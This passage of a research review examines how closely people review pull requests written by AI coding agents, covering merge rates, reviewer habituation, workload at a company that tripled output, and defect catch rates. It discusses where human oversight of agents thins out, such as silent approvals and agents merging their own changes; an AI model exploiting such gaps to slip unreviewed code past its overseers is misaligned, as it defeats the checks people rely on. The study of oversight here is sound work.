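| Only the author, or the developer who invoked the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

If the developer who invoked the agent counts as the author, someone independent of the author took part in 25.4% of agent-written pull requests, compared with 48.0% of human-written ones. The share for agent-written pull requests rises to 65.5% if the agent counts as the author, because the developer then counts as an independent reviewer.

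Which count is better depends on the purpose of the review. A developer who had an agent write the shop's password-reset code may notice that the tokens are guessable, because they didn't write the code themselves. But if they forgot to ask for links that expire, they may well not notice that the expiry check is missing. The lower count is more useful if the purpose is to spread knowledge of the code. At most one person knows the code when an agent writes it and only the agent's user reviews it, compared with two when one person writes it and another reviews it.

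Even the 40.1% may overstate how many developers examined their agent's work. It covers pull requests where the developer was the only person in the discussion, and a developer can join one just to answer a bot.

Projects that merge some changes without review seem to choose them partly by type. In these projects, nobody visibly reviewed 69% of the agents' changes to tests, 41% of their refactorings (which reorganise code without changing what it does) and 25% of their bug fixes. For human-written changes, the rates ranged only from 8% to 14%. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that projects sort agents' changes by perceived risk, which would be closer to calibrated trust than to general carelessness. However, tests may be a poor place to save effort, since a test that checks too little can let later mistakes through.

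### Who merges the change

In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) looked at who merged the pull requests in AIDev. The account that opened the pull request also merged it for 77.5% of merged agent-written pull requests and 57.6% of merged human-written ones. The researchers warn that oversight may suffer if an agent both writes and merges a change.

Agents rarely seem to merge their own work, though. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) found that automated accounts merged only 54 pull requests, 0.24% of the merged ones it covers. A person had already completed a review in 33 of these. The other 21 had no recorded review, but the log shows only which account performed the merge, so a person may have made the decision in advance, for example by setting the project to merge changes automatically once all tests pass. Most of the same-account merges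 that Yoshioka and colleagues counted are therefore probably developers merging code that their own agents wrote.

### Why studies disagree about merge speed

Agarwal and colleagues found that projects merged pull requests written by agents several times faster than those written by people. By early 2026, the median time to merge was two to three hours for agents' pull requests and about eight hours for people's.

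How quickly a project merges or closes an agent's pull request depends heavily on the agent. In *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, Nachuma and Zibran (2026) found that the median time in AIDev was under an hour for Codex, nine hours for Devin and 13 hours for Copilot. Because Codex wrote most of the pull requests in the subset, an average over all agents makes decisions on agent code look fast. A study of Copilot alone might find that projects take longer to decide on agent code than on human code.

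Part of the difference may come from where developers talk to the agent. With Copilot, a maintainer assigns a task on GitHub and the agent opens the pull request, so much of their discussion happens in public. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read the histories of 364 merged pull requests for *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*. Reviewers had asked for changes or edited the code in 29 of the 49 pull requests by Copilot, 25 of the 107 by Devin and one of the 167 by Codex. A developer using Codex may have asked for changes before opening the pull request, in an exchange that researchers can't see.

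A project may therefore merge a pull request within minutes because the change is easy, such as a corrected typo in the documentation, or because the maintainers trust the developer who submitted it. The developer may also be the maintainer and have read the code beforehand, or nobody may have read it. If a project merges the 400-line password reset two minutes after the pull request opens, nobody read it carefully in those two minutes, but someone may have done so earlier.

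### Acceptance depends on which projects are compared

Acceptance rates also vary with the sample in these three studies. The rates for Peralta and colleagues and for *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) are calculated from each study's counts of merged and rejected pull requests.

| Study | Pull requests included | Codex | Devin | Copilot |
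|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nachuma and Zibran | Over 100 stars, including undecided ones | 82.6% | 53.8% | 43.0% |
| Peralta and colleagues | At least 500 stars, decided only, excluding those that only bots reviewed | 71.0% | 53.6% | 58.7% |
| Mazloomzadeh and colleagues | Python projects with over 100 stars, decided only, up to November 2025 | 90.0% | 37.8% | 69.4% |

Copilot does worse than Devin in the first study and better in the other two. One reason is that Nachuma and Zibran count undecided pull requests as not merged, and Copilot had an unusually large share of them.

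Comparisons with people depend even more on which projects are included. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) covers code that sets up servers and networks. When developers didn't disclose that an agent had written a pull request, projects merged 87.4% of them, 8.5 percentage points more than for human-written ones. Within the same repositories, however, the merge rate was 4 points lower than for human-written pull requests. When developers did disclose it, the merge rate was 2.6 points lower than for human-written pull requests overall and 10.4 points lower within the same repositories.

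Agents can have a higher overall merge rate than people even when each project merges a smaller share of agents' changes than of people's. This can happen when agents do more of their work in projects that accept nearly everything. Suppose a one-person project merges 95% of human-written changes and 90% of agent-written ones, while a large project merges 70% and 60%. If agents send 90% of their changes to the small project and people send only 30% of theirs there, the overall merge rate is 87% for agents and about 78% for people.

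Studies that compare pull requests from similar settings tend to find that agents' are accepted less often than humans'. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites one study that found this within the same popular repositories, and another that found it for Claude Code among pull requests from the same authors and projects. Acceptance rates can't show whether this is because reviewers are stricter with agents or because the agents' changes are worse.

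### What counts as a comment

Agarwal and colleagues found that 50.2% of agent-written pull requests received no review comments, compared with 37.9% of human-written ones. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) summarises work by Zhong and colleagues, who seem to have found the opposite. In 278,790 review conversations, people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

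Both findings can be true, because reviewers may comment on agent code less often but need more rounds of discussion when they do.

The comparison also depends on whose comments count. The figures from Duma and colleagues for the shared repositories give these averages:

| Comments counted | Per agent-authored pull request | Per human-written pull request |
|---|---|---|
| All comments | 2.40 | 1.79 |
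| People's comments only | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| People's comments, excluding commands to AI tools and other automation | 0.43 | 0.74 |

So agent-authored pull requests get a third more discussion by the first measure and about 40% less by the last. Even the last measure includes short remarks such as "thanks" as well as detailed criticism.

More review comments don't necessarily mean better oversight. Nachuma and Zibran found that having at least one review was the strongest predictor that an agent's pull request would be merged. But Yoshioka and colleagues found that each additional reviewer comment was associated with 2.8% lower odds of a merge for agents' pull requests and 2.7% higher odds for human-written ones. Perhaps people tend to review agents' changes that they expect to accept, and comment at length only when a change needs a lot of repair.

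This kind of selection also makes it hard to compare human and AI reviewers. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) found a merge rate of 68.4% for agent-authored pull requests that only people reviewed, compared with 45.2% for those that only AI tools reviewed. The rates may differ because people improved the changes they reviewed, or because they ignored the ones they didn't want.

### Whether lightly reviewed code causes more trouble later

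Comparing reviewed and unreviewed changes wouldn't show how much review helps, because people probably review risky-looking changes more often. If 5% of reviewed changes later needed a fix and only 3% of unreviewed ones did, review might still have prevented many failures. The available studies mostly compare merged agent code with merged human code, which doesn't isolate the effect of review either.

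In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) looked for fixes in the 30 days after a merge in AIDev repositories with at least 500 stars. They first searched for later pull requests that fixed a bug and edited one of the same files. They then used an AI model, which they had checked against human judgements, to classify whether the later change fixed a problem the earlier one had introduced. A researcher relabelled a sample and judged 90% of the fixes the model had identified in it to be correct.

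Of 4,505 merged agent-authored pull requests, 22.9% had a possible fix, but only 4.5% had a confirmed one. Over the period with data for both groups, 3.7% of agent-authored merges needed a confirmed fix, compared with 2.3% of human-written ones. Within the same repositories, the odds of needing a confirmed fix were 1.62 times as high for agent-authored merges, with a plausible range from 1.10 to 2.39.

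The design may exaggerate this gap. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues searched for fixes only among the pull requests in their dataset. AIDev has only a sample of the human-written ones, about eight per repository, so many fixes by people were probably missing. Their absence would lower the count of fixes for human code more, because people made 89% of the fixes found for human code and 27% of those for agent code. If the sample contained half of people's fixes, adding the rest would lower the ratio from about 1.6 to about 1.1.

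Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared bug rates in 2,275 merged agent-authored pull requests and 2,275 merged human-written ones from popular Python projects. The agents' changes introduced bugs about as often as people's or less often, and most of the differences weren't statistically significant.

Other researchers measure how long merged lines last before somebody changes or deletes them. *Will It Survive?* (2026) follows 648,959 lines in 215 AIDev repositories. At any given time, an agent's line was 17% less likely to be modified than a human-written line in the same repository (plausible range 7% to 25%). This estimate gives every pull request equal weight, however many lines it added.

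Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, ran 88 analyses of the same code to test how much such results depend on the method. One choice is whether to include code that a tool generated or developers copied from another project. Such code made up 34.1% of the humans' lines but under 4% of the agents' lines. When every line had equal weight, the share of the humans' lines that were later modified was 30% without this code and 50% with it, because updating a copied library can replace all its lines at once.

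The analyses almost never found that code from the agents developers supervise more closely, mainly Copilot, was shorter-lived than human code. In comparisons across repositories, 15 of 22 analyses found that Devin's code was modified sooner than human code when they treated each line as independent evidence, but only three did after allowing for the fact that the same edit often changes many lines in a repository. Comparisons within repositories found no difference for Devin.

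Rahman and colleagues also found that people made most of the later modifications to agent code, whichever way the modifications were counted. In the sample studied by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, the agent that wrote the code also made 69.6% of the fixes to it. Fixes are only one kind of modification, but the contrast is another reason to suspect that this sample missed many fixes by people.

Survival is also a weak measure of quality. Developers change code to add features as well as to repair it, and they may leave code alone because nobody uses it, understands it or has noticed its faults.

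## Repository records over time: whether reviewers grow less careful

Researchers have to follow the same reviewers for months to learn whether they become less careful as they get used to an agent. Comparing agents' pull requests with people's doesn't show this. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) used AIDev to follow reviewers over time, and found that they approved more and commented less as they gained experience with agents' code. They concluded that the most likely cause was reflexive approval under a growing workload. But they couldn't measure whether the code was getting better, which would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments.

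### The same 400 reviewers, early and late

Yu and colleagues selected the 400 people who had reviewed at least ten agent-authored pull requests. Between January and July 2025, these people submitted 11,429 reviews, with a median of 17 each. The researchers compared the first half of each person's reviews with the second half. They also divided each person's reviews into tenths, from earliest to latest, and combined the reviews in each tenth across all reviewers.

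| Measure | Periods compared | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | Halves | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Reviews that approved the change | First and last tenth | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | First and last tenth | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on particular lines, per review | First and last tenth | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Median time from opening to review | Halves | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |

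The two approval figures describe the same trend, but the tenths show a bigger rise because they compare only its start and end. Both figures pool all reviews, so the busiest reviewers count for more, and 52 reviewers submitted at least 50 reviews each. Giving every reviewer equal weight hardly changes the result for the halves, with approval rising from 30.5% to 36.6%. Yu and colleagues also give change-request rates of 11.2% and 5.6% for the halves, which looks like a mistake because their figures for the tenths imply about 9% and 7%.

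Of the 400 reviewers, 52% approved more often in their later half, 28% approved less often and 20% didn't change.

On GitHub, a reviewer can approve a change, request changes or just comment, and about 61% of the reviews in the first tenth were only comments. An approval rate of 30% therefore doesn't mean that reviewers turned down the other 70%. Yu and colleagues also counted reviews, not pull requests, so someone who comments twice on the shop's password reset and then approves it has an approval rate of 33%, even though they accepted the change.

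The rate can therefore rise because reviewers go through fewer rounds before approving. If they eventually approved every change, a rise from 30.1% to 36.8% would mean that the average number of reviews per change fell from 3.3 to 2.7. Reviewers might need fewer rounds because the code was better from the start, or because they were easier to satisfy.

### Whether fewer comments mean less care

Yu and colleagues favour habituation over justified trust as the explanation because comments fell by 22%. They argue that reviewers whose trust was justified would approve more often but inspect the code as closely as before. This conflicts with the reading-time model described earlier, in which even a careful reviewer spends less time on code from a more reliable agent.

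The number of comments also depends on how many problems there are to comment on. Suppose an agent's changes contain 1.25 problems on average and a reviewer notices 80% of them, so the reviewer writes an average of one comment per review. If the agent improves to one problem per change, the average falls to 0.8 comments. If the agent doesn't improve but the reviewer notices only 64% of the problems, the average also falls to 0.8, so the repository history looks the same in both cases.

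Much of the fall in comments may follow from the rise in approvals. A reviewer on GitHub can approve a change without writing anything, but has to write something to comment or request changes. Between the first and last tenth, the share of reviews that didn't approve the change fell from 72.1% to 57.6%, a relative drop of 20%, which is almost the same as the drop in comments. If approvals rarely came with comments on particular lines, reviewers wrote about 1.4 such comments per non-approving review in both periods.

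This also weakens another of the study's arguments. Yu and colleagues found that reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most (a correlation of −0.56), and took this as a sign of declining effort. But replacing a critical review with a silent approval both raises the approval rate and reduces comments. Among reviewers whose approval rates stayed about the same, comments didn't fall.

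### What the checks rule out

All four agents with enough data to analyse received updates in 2025, so Yu and colleagues tried to separate the effect of a reviewer's experience from that of the calendar date. For each of 343 reviewers, they estimated how approval varied with the number of reviews completed and with the date. Approval tended to rise with experience, and the date seemed to make little difference.

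This test is weak because reviewers gain experience as time passes. If someone reviews two changes every week, their count of past reviews is always twice the number of weeks, so no statistical method can separate the effect of experience from the effect of the date. Only reviewers who worked at an uneven pace help to separate them, and 17 reviews per person is very little data. The test therefore can't rule out that approvals rose because the agents improved.

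The researchers also checked whether later changes were easier. The median number of changed lines stayed about the same, which makes it less likely that agents had moved on to trivial edits. But size is a poor guide to quality, because the code for a password reset is about as long with guessable tokens as with secure ones.

Reviewers might also have become more lenient towards everyone. Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same repositories. The share of reviews that approved agents' changes rose from 30.7% in January 2025 to 41.7% in July, while the share that approved people's changes fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. The July rate for people's changes was lower still, but it comes from only 207 reviews.

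So general leniency is an unlikely explanation. But the comparison can't distinguish reviewers getting used to agents from agents writing better code, because either would affect only the agents' pull requests. It also compares groups of reviewers from month to month, because only 26 people reviewed enough of agents' changes in both periods to be followed individually. Developers could also have handed more routine work to agents and kept the difficult work for themselves, which would raise approval rates for agents and lower them for people even if nobody reviewed differently.

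The results for each agent are uneven:

| Agent | Reviewers | Rise in approval rate, in percentage points | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 241 | 9.1 | 5.8 to 12.3 |
| Devin | 95 | 3.8 | −0.8 to 8.3 |
| Codex | 51 | 1.8 | −6.4 to 9.6 |
| Cursor | 18 | −1.4 | −14.8 to 10.3 |

Only the rise in approval for Copilot is clearly more than chance. But among people who reviewed several agents' work, approval rose by about nine or ten points for each of Copilot, Codex and Devin. Yu and colleagues see this as a hint that the cause lies with the reviewers and not with any one agent. Improvement in all three agents could also explain the pattern, which rests on just 75 combinations of reviewer and agent.

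Yu and colleagues don't test one further explanation, which would be consistent with the results of all these checks. Maintainers who review Copilot's work have often assigned it the task, and with practice they may learn which tasks the agent can handle and how to describe them. After a few disappointing attempts, for example, they might ask for single-use links that expire in an hour, get better code and approve it sooner. Their approval rate would then rise with experience, only for agents' work and without any change in the size of the submissions, even if they reviewed just as carefully.

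### Earned trust, workload or habituation

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations for their results. Reviewers may have learned that the agents deserved more trust, they may have had too much to review, or they may have started approving out of habit.

The main sign of workload is the longer wait before a review, which rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. This wait is counted from when somebody opened the pull request, so it doesn't show how long the reviewer spent reading. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) points out that the time until a merge also depends on when reviewers are available, how the automated tests run and how a project organises its work. Yu and colleagues don't report how many changes each reviewer had waiting. They found no clear link between how much a reviewer's waiting time rose and how much more likely that reviewer became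 to approve changes. We would expect such a link if overloaded reviewers had been approving changes without checking them carefully.

Workload and habituation can also occur together. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) warns that fatigue can lead to shallow or skipped reviews. The study took place at a large multinational company and included interviews with 24 developers who had a lot to review. On GitHub, reviews by tired reviewers would look much the same as reviews by habituated ones.

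If reviewers' trust in the agent is justified, approvals should rise mainly because more of the changes are good. If reviewers approve by reflex, they should also approve more of the changes that contain serious defects. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they lack a direct measure of code quality over time, so they can't test which explanation is right.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues identified later fixes to agents' changes in AIDev, and someone could use these to test whether experienced reviewers let more of the faulty changes through. But they confirmed fixes for only about 200 changes, and many of these probably had no repeat reviewer, so the test would detect only a very large decline in care.

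The experiments also don't establish whether the 400 reviewers' behavior reflects earned trust or habituation, and the two explanations remain about equally plausible. Anthropic's testers stopped fewer dangerous commands late in a session than early in one, but they were making quick decisions in a single session, not reviewing code over months.

### Comments that stayed just as specific

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), two of whom had worked on the first study, analyzed the same 11,429 reviews again in a follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics*. They found the same rise in approvals, but this isn't an independent replication because they used the same data.

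This time the researchers examined the wording of 10,104 comments on particular lines of code. If reviewers were commenting only as a formality, their comments might become vaguer, more repetitive or less useful to the author. The researchers measured how varied the vocabulary was and how often reviewers named specific files, functions or lines. They also counted comments that contained a question, a call for action or a block of code.

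None of these measures declined significantly. In the first tenth of reviews, 73.3% of comments asked for something or included code, compared with 70.7% in the last. The average comment had 17.6 words at first and 17.5 at the end. The results were similar when the researchers looked only at longer comments, and when they compared each person's early comments with their later ones.

This is only partial evidence against a general decline in effort, because people who approve a change without reading it don't leave comments to analyse. If reviewers read some changes as carefully as ever and approved others unread, the comments they left would still be specific. Half the comments also had 11 words or fewer, which gives such measures little text to analyse.

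The follow-up did find that reviewers' comments changed in other ways. The researchers used an AI model to represent each comment as a point, with comments of similar meaning close together. On average, a reviewer's early and late comments were further apart than two random halves of that reviewer's comments. The researchers suggest using this distance to monitor habituation.

But the distance may have little to do with care, because comments from the same week often concern the same part of a project. A reviewer who spent March on the login page and June on invoices would write about different things, however carefully they read. A classifier that used these distances to guess whether comments came from the later half scored 0.74 on the main accuracy measure, while always guessing "later" scored 0.71.

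The two papers also describe approval of human-written pull requests differently. The first reports that it declined, while the follow-up reports no clear trend over the same months. Both accounts make it unlikely that reviewers became more lenient toward everyone, but the follow-up gives less reason to think that they became stricter with people while relaxing with agents.

### More changes reviewed, perhaps less closely

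Agarwal and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon found a trend that seems to go the other way. In mid-2025, over 50% of the merged agent-authored pull requests in their sample had no visible human review. By February 2026 the share had fallen to about 12%, close to the stable rate of about 14% for human-written ones. These figures pool all pull requests, so large projects count for more. The 34.5% given earlier is higher than the February share because it weights every project equally and includes the early months.

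A minority of projects accounts for most of the change. The median project left almost no agent-authored pull requests unreviewed at any point. The share of projects that merged all their agent-authored pull requests without review fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% by February 2026. The median time to merge agents' changes also rose, from about 20 minutes to two or three hours.

The trend combines all the agents, so a change in their mix may explain some of it. If Codex's share of the pull requests fell, visible review could rise without any developer changing their habits, because Codex users may do more of their checking before they open a pull request. Much of the added review may also have come from the developers who invoked the agents, since review by others grew only modestly.

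Agarwal and colleagues present their trend as running opposite to the habituation that Yu and colleagues report. But both can be true. Agarwal and colleagues count whether anyone reviewed a change at all, so a one-line remark counts as much as an hour of close reading. Yu and colleagues look only at reviews that took place, so changes without a review don't enter their figures. If defective changes are as likely to get a review as others, then

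share of defective changes stopped = share of changes reviewed × catch rate among reviewed changes.

Suppose a project reviews 50% of its agent's changes and the reviewers catch 60% of the defective ones they see. They stop 30% of all defective changes. If the project later reviews 88% of changes but the catch rate drops to 40%, they stop 35%. The project stops a larger share of defects even though its reviewers have become much less effective. That share would fall below the original 30% only if the catch rate dropped below about 34%.

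Wider coverage can make reviewers look less careful when their behavior hasn't changed. Suppose a reviewer consistently approves in 25% of reviews of difficult changes and 60% of reviews of routine ones, and averages 1.2 comments per review on difficult changes and 0.4 on routine ones. If routine changes grow from 15% to 35% of this person's reviews, the overall approval rate rises from 30% to 37%, and comments fall from about 1.1 to 0.9 per review. The rise in approvals matches the one Yu and colleagues found between the early and late halves.

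Such a shift is plausible, since some projects had been accepting agents' tests and refactorings without review. It can't explain everything, because the Carnegie Mellon trend mostly begins just before the other study's data end. The two studies also don't follow the same people. Together they don't show whether individual reviewers became less careful, but they give some reason to think that more agent code now gets at least a brief look.

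### A company that tripled its output

Public repositories don't show how reviewers cope when an employer sets a production target. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By the end of the study, about 90% of pull requests carried a label attributing them to AI.

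The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them, so the load per reviewer doubled. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Only human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
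| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Here, people reviewed a smaller share of pull requests, and their visible scrutiny also fell. Among the pull requests that a person reviewed, the share with a written comment dropped from about 44% to 31%.

The median reviewer, though, still gave about three reviews with comments per month throughout, while silent approvals roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had time for a certain number of detailed reviews, and the additional changes got a silent approval, an automated review or both. This supports workload as the explanation more than habituation, but habituation may also have played a part, since attentive reviewers who saw twice as many changes might have found more to comment on.

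Company policy also accounted for part of the shift. Late in the study, the company began sending pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, so some changes received no human review.

Reviewers didn't seem to review AI-written changes less carefully than others. After June 2025, pull requests with the AI label received about 9% more human comments than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, and were about as likely to get a human review. This doesn't fit well with a growing habit of approving agents' work in particular. But the label wasn't assigned at random, and by the end few unlabelled pull requests were left to compare.

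The company's records contain only rough signs of quality. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. The researchers see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that reverts and quick fixes miss many defects. For example, neither count would include a guessable reset token until someone noticed it.

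If quality did hold steady, agents may have made fewer mistakes, the automated reviewers may have caught more of them, or the missing human comments might have prevented few defects anyway. The study can't separate these explanations. It also can't show whether review weakened because the agents improved, because each of Anthropic's three model releases during the period coincided with a steep rise in how much the developers used AI.

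### Open-source AI projects in 2026

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) compared merged pull requests from early 2024, before coding agents were common, with those from October 2025 onwards. Their public data covers more than 2,000 repositories connected with AI development and runs to June 2026. They had to infer AI use from visible traces, so some of the pull requests they class as written without AI probably contain AI code.

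People formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without detected AI use, the same share as in early 2024. The rate for pull requests with detected AI use was typically eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor.

By June 2026, reviewers wrote 64% fewer comments per thousand changed lines on pull requests with AI use than they had on pull requests in early 2024, and 54% fewer on those without detected AI use. Bodkin and colleagues think this suggests reviewers were paying less attention. But since comments fell almost as far on code without detected AI use, habituation to agents can't easily explain the whole decline.

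A simpler explanation is that there was more code to review. The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code than in early 2024, or about 2.8 times as much. If reviewers wrote the same number of comments on that much more code, comments per line would fall to about 35% of their former level. This calculation is rough, because the median contributor's increase isn't the same as the increase in all code. Still, a similar pattern appeared at the company, where people wrote about as many detailed reviews as before while the amount of code multiplied.

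Oversight was lowest for 42 accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter, apparently with the help of automation. The share of these accounts' pull requests that people reviewed fell from about 50% in early 2024 to under 30%. In repositories that were active throughout, it fell less, to about 40%.

The direction of the trend depends on which comments researchers count, as it does in comparisons between agents and people. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) reports that comments per merged pull request rose about fourfold in vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs for running language models. This count includes bots and general discussion but excludes comments on specific lines, so it doesn't contradict the fall that Bodkin and colleagues found.

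Some people at AI companies do link their reduced reading to better models. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher known online as roon, who wrote that staff have "really no choice" but to have a second copy of the company's Astra model read the first copy's output. According to roon, people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. This is one person's account, and it does not show whether more defects got through as a result.

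None of these studies measures the share of defects that reviewers catch, so they can't show whether that share falls as agents become more reliable. A company could investigate this by recording which model wrote each change and how closely people reviewed it, then tracing later defects back to the changes that caused them. Bodkin and colleagues describe a similar proposal by Chan and colleagues, in which companies would compare the human and automated review that defective work had received. Even these records would leave out defects that nobody discovered, unless the company had planted them.

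## Change size and reading speed: how much a reviewer can take in

At the company that tripled its output, the typical reviewer wrote about as many detailed reviews per month as before, even though there was far more code to check. This may be because people can read only so much code carefully. Long before agents existed, programmers had a rule of thumb that reviewers should read 200 to 400 lines at a time, at under about 500 lines an hour. The evidence for the rule is too weak to justify such precise numbers, and it all comes from code written by people.

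### Where the 400-line rule comes from

The rule comes from SmartBear, which sells code review software. Its account on CMCrossroads, a website for software developers, describes a Cisco team that used its product for ten months, ending in May 2006. Fifty developers reviewed every change to a teleconferencing program, and the software recorded the number of lines, the time spent and the defects found. The 2,500 reviews covered 3.2 million lines, an average of 1,280 lines per review. That is over three times the recommended maximum, though a few very large reviews may account for much of the excess.

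Reviewers found fewer defects when they read quickly, and fewer per line in larger reviews, with a steep drop above 200 lines. SmartBear concluded that 200 lines is a good limit for a review, that 400 is the maximum, and that reviewers should stop after an hour. It suspected that anyone reviewing more than 1,000 lines an hour wasn't really looking at the code. In a white paper, SmartBear makes the stronger claim that reviewers find almost no defects per line in reviews of more than 400 lines.

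These results are correlations from a company with a product to sell. In *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, a summary of the full study, Conley notes that it had no control group. The defects logged in the software weren't reliable enough to use, so the analysts read the discussions in 300 randomly chosen reviews. They counted a defect whenever a review led to a change in the code, so a clearer variable name counted as much as a repaired security hole. Reviewers found no defects in 61% of the 300 reviews.

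The larger problem is that nobody knew how many defects the code contained. Reviewers may find less per line in a large change because they miss more, or because there is less to find. For example, a 2,000-line change that mostly renames a function may contain fewer defects than a 30-line fix that is easy to get wrong. The Cisco data can't distinguish between the two explanations, and neither can the fall in comments per thousand lines that Bodkin and colleagues found.

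The reading-speed data also don't show that slower reviewers find more defects per hour. According to Conley, reviewers found defects at a fairly constant rate per hour, whatever the size of the change, and SmartBear tells teams to expect about 15 an hour. At that rate, a reviewer finds about 38 defects per thousand lines when reading 400 lines an hour, and 15 when reading 1,000. The faster reviewer looks much worse by this measure but finds just as many defects in the same time. The speed limit still makes sense for a team that wants every line checked thoroughly.

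In about 15% of SmartBear's Cisco reviews, the author had annotated the code beforehand, and reviewers found hardly any defects in it. SmartBear examined a sample of these reviews and concluded that authors had caught their own mistakes while explaining the code. Conley thought it more likely that the explanations made reviewers less inclined to object. This finding may matter more now that agents describe their own changes. If SmartBear is right, an agent's description helps only if the agent rechecks its code while writing it, but on Conley's explanation a persuasive description might lead reviewers to miss more defects.

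### Other evidence on reading speed and participation

Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, found a link between reading speed and results in better-controlled data. They analysed 371 programs in one data set and 246 in another, written by programmers following the personal software process, in which developers review their own work and keep detailed records of their time and mistakes. After Kemerer and Paulk accounted for developers' ability and other factors, reading speed still predicted the share of defects removed. At 200 lines an hour or less, people found more than half of the defects in code and nearly two thirds of those in designs.

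This is a catch rate, so it avoids the main problem with the Cisco data, although it can include only defects that somebody eventually found. It is still a correlation, because the study didn't assign reading speeds at random. The developers were also checking their own programs, so they already knew what the code was supposed to do, whereas a person reviewing an agent's change has to work that out first.

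*The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2014) tested whether parts of the code with less review had more bugs after release. It covered four releases of three open-source projects: Qt, a toolkit for building applications, and VTK and ITK, which process images. The study counted the bugs that developers fixed in each part in the six months after release, and allowed for differences in size, complexity, earlier bugs, recent changes and the number of authors.

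The parts of the software where reviewers participated least had up to five more bugs than otherwise expected. The parts with the smallest share of changes reviewed had up to two more, but that share clearly mattered in only two of the four releases. This may be because more than 95% of changes in Qt and ITK had a review, which left little variation to study.

The result gives some reason to worry about silent approvals, because McIntosh and colleagues suspected that approving changes without discussion adds little. But reviewers may also have avoided the code that was hardest to understand, which would have had more bugs anyway.

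He and colleagues, who studied the company that tripled its output, cite a 2018 case study at Google by Sadowski and colleagues as evidence that larger changes attract more review attention. This is compatible with the Cisco data if reviewers spend more time on a large change overall but less on each line. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* cites a 2015 study by Bosu and colleagues, which found that the share of useful review comments falls as a change touches more files.

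### A 2,000-line change approved in half an hour

Suppose a coding agent opens a pull request with 2,000 changed lines. At 400 lines an hour, reading it takes five hours, or five sittings under SmartBear's one-hour limit. A reviewer who approves it after 30 minutes either read at 4,000 lines an hour or didn't read all of it.

A rough calculation shows how much they might miss. Suppose that reading at 200 lines an hour finds half the defects, which is close to what Kemerer and Paulk found, and that each further pass at that speed finds half of what remains. This gives the same kind of curve as the earlier model of reading time. With *d* still the catch rate and *v* the number of lines read per hour,

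*d* = 1 − 0.5^(200/*v*).

| Time spent on 2,000 lines | Lines per hour | Catch rate in this illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 200 | 50% |
| 5 hours | 400 | 29% |
| 2 hours | 1,000 | 13% |
| 30 minutes | 4,000 | 3% |

Nobody has tested this curve on agents' code, and the percentages at high speeds are guesses. But they illustrate how a reviewer could read for five hours and still miss most defects.

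A quick approval can still be careful. If a tool generated 1,800 lines of a 2,000-line change, the reviewer could skip those and read the other 200 in half an hour, at 400 lines an hour. This explanation may apply less often to agents' changes, because Rahman and colleagues found much less generated or copied code among agents' lines than among people's.

The reviewer may also know which 200 lines matter most and spend longer on them, which an average reading speed doesn't show. In the 400-line password reset, the lines that create and check the token deserve far more time than the layout of the email. A person who spends 20 minutes on those lines and skims the rest might catch the guessable token that someone else misses after an hour of reading everything at the same pace.

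### Whether agents write larger changes

The evidence on the size of agents' changes is mixed. At the company studied by He and colleagues, pull requests labelled as AI-written had a median of 66 changed lines after the mandate to double output, compared with 41 for other pull requests. The median for all pull requests rose from 35 lines in early 2025 to 61 in April 2026.

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found less of a difference between merged pull requests by agents and by people in popular open-source Python projects. They compared the two groups on several measures, including changed lines, changed files and commits, and most of the differences were small in practical terms.

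This comparison includes only merged changes, so it may leave out many of the agents' largest ones. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* reports that Destefanis and colleagues found larger changes were less likely to be merged for every agent they studied. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues describe two contrasting pull requests by Codex to the same project. Maintainers merged a narrow change to the test settings within about a day, without any recorded discussion, while a broad change took about two weeks and several revisions.

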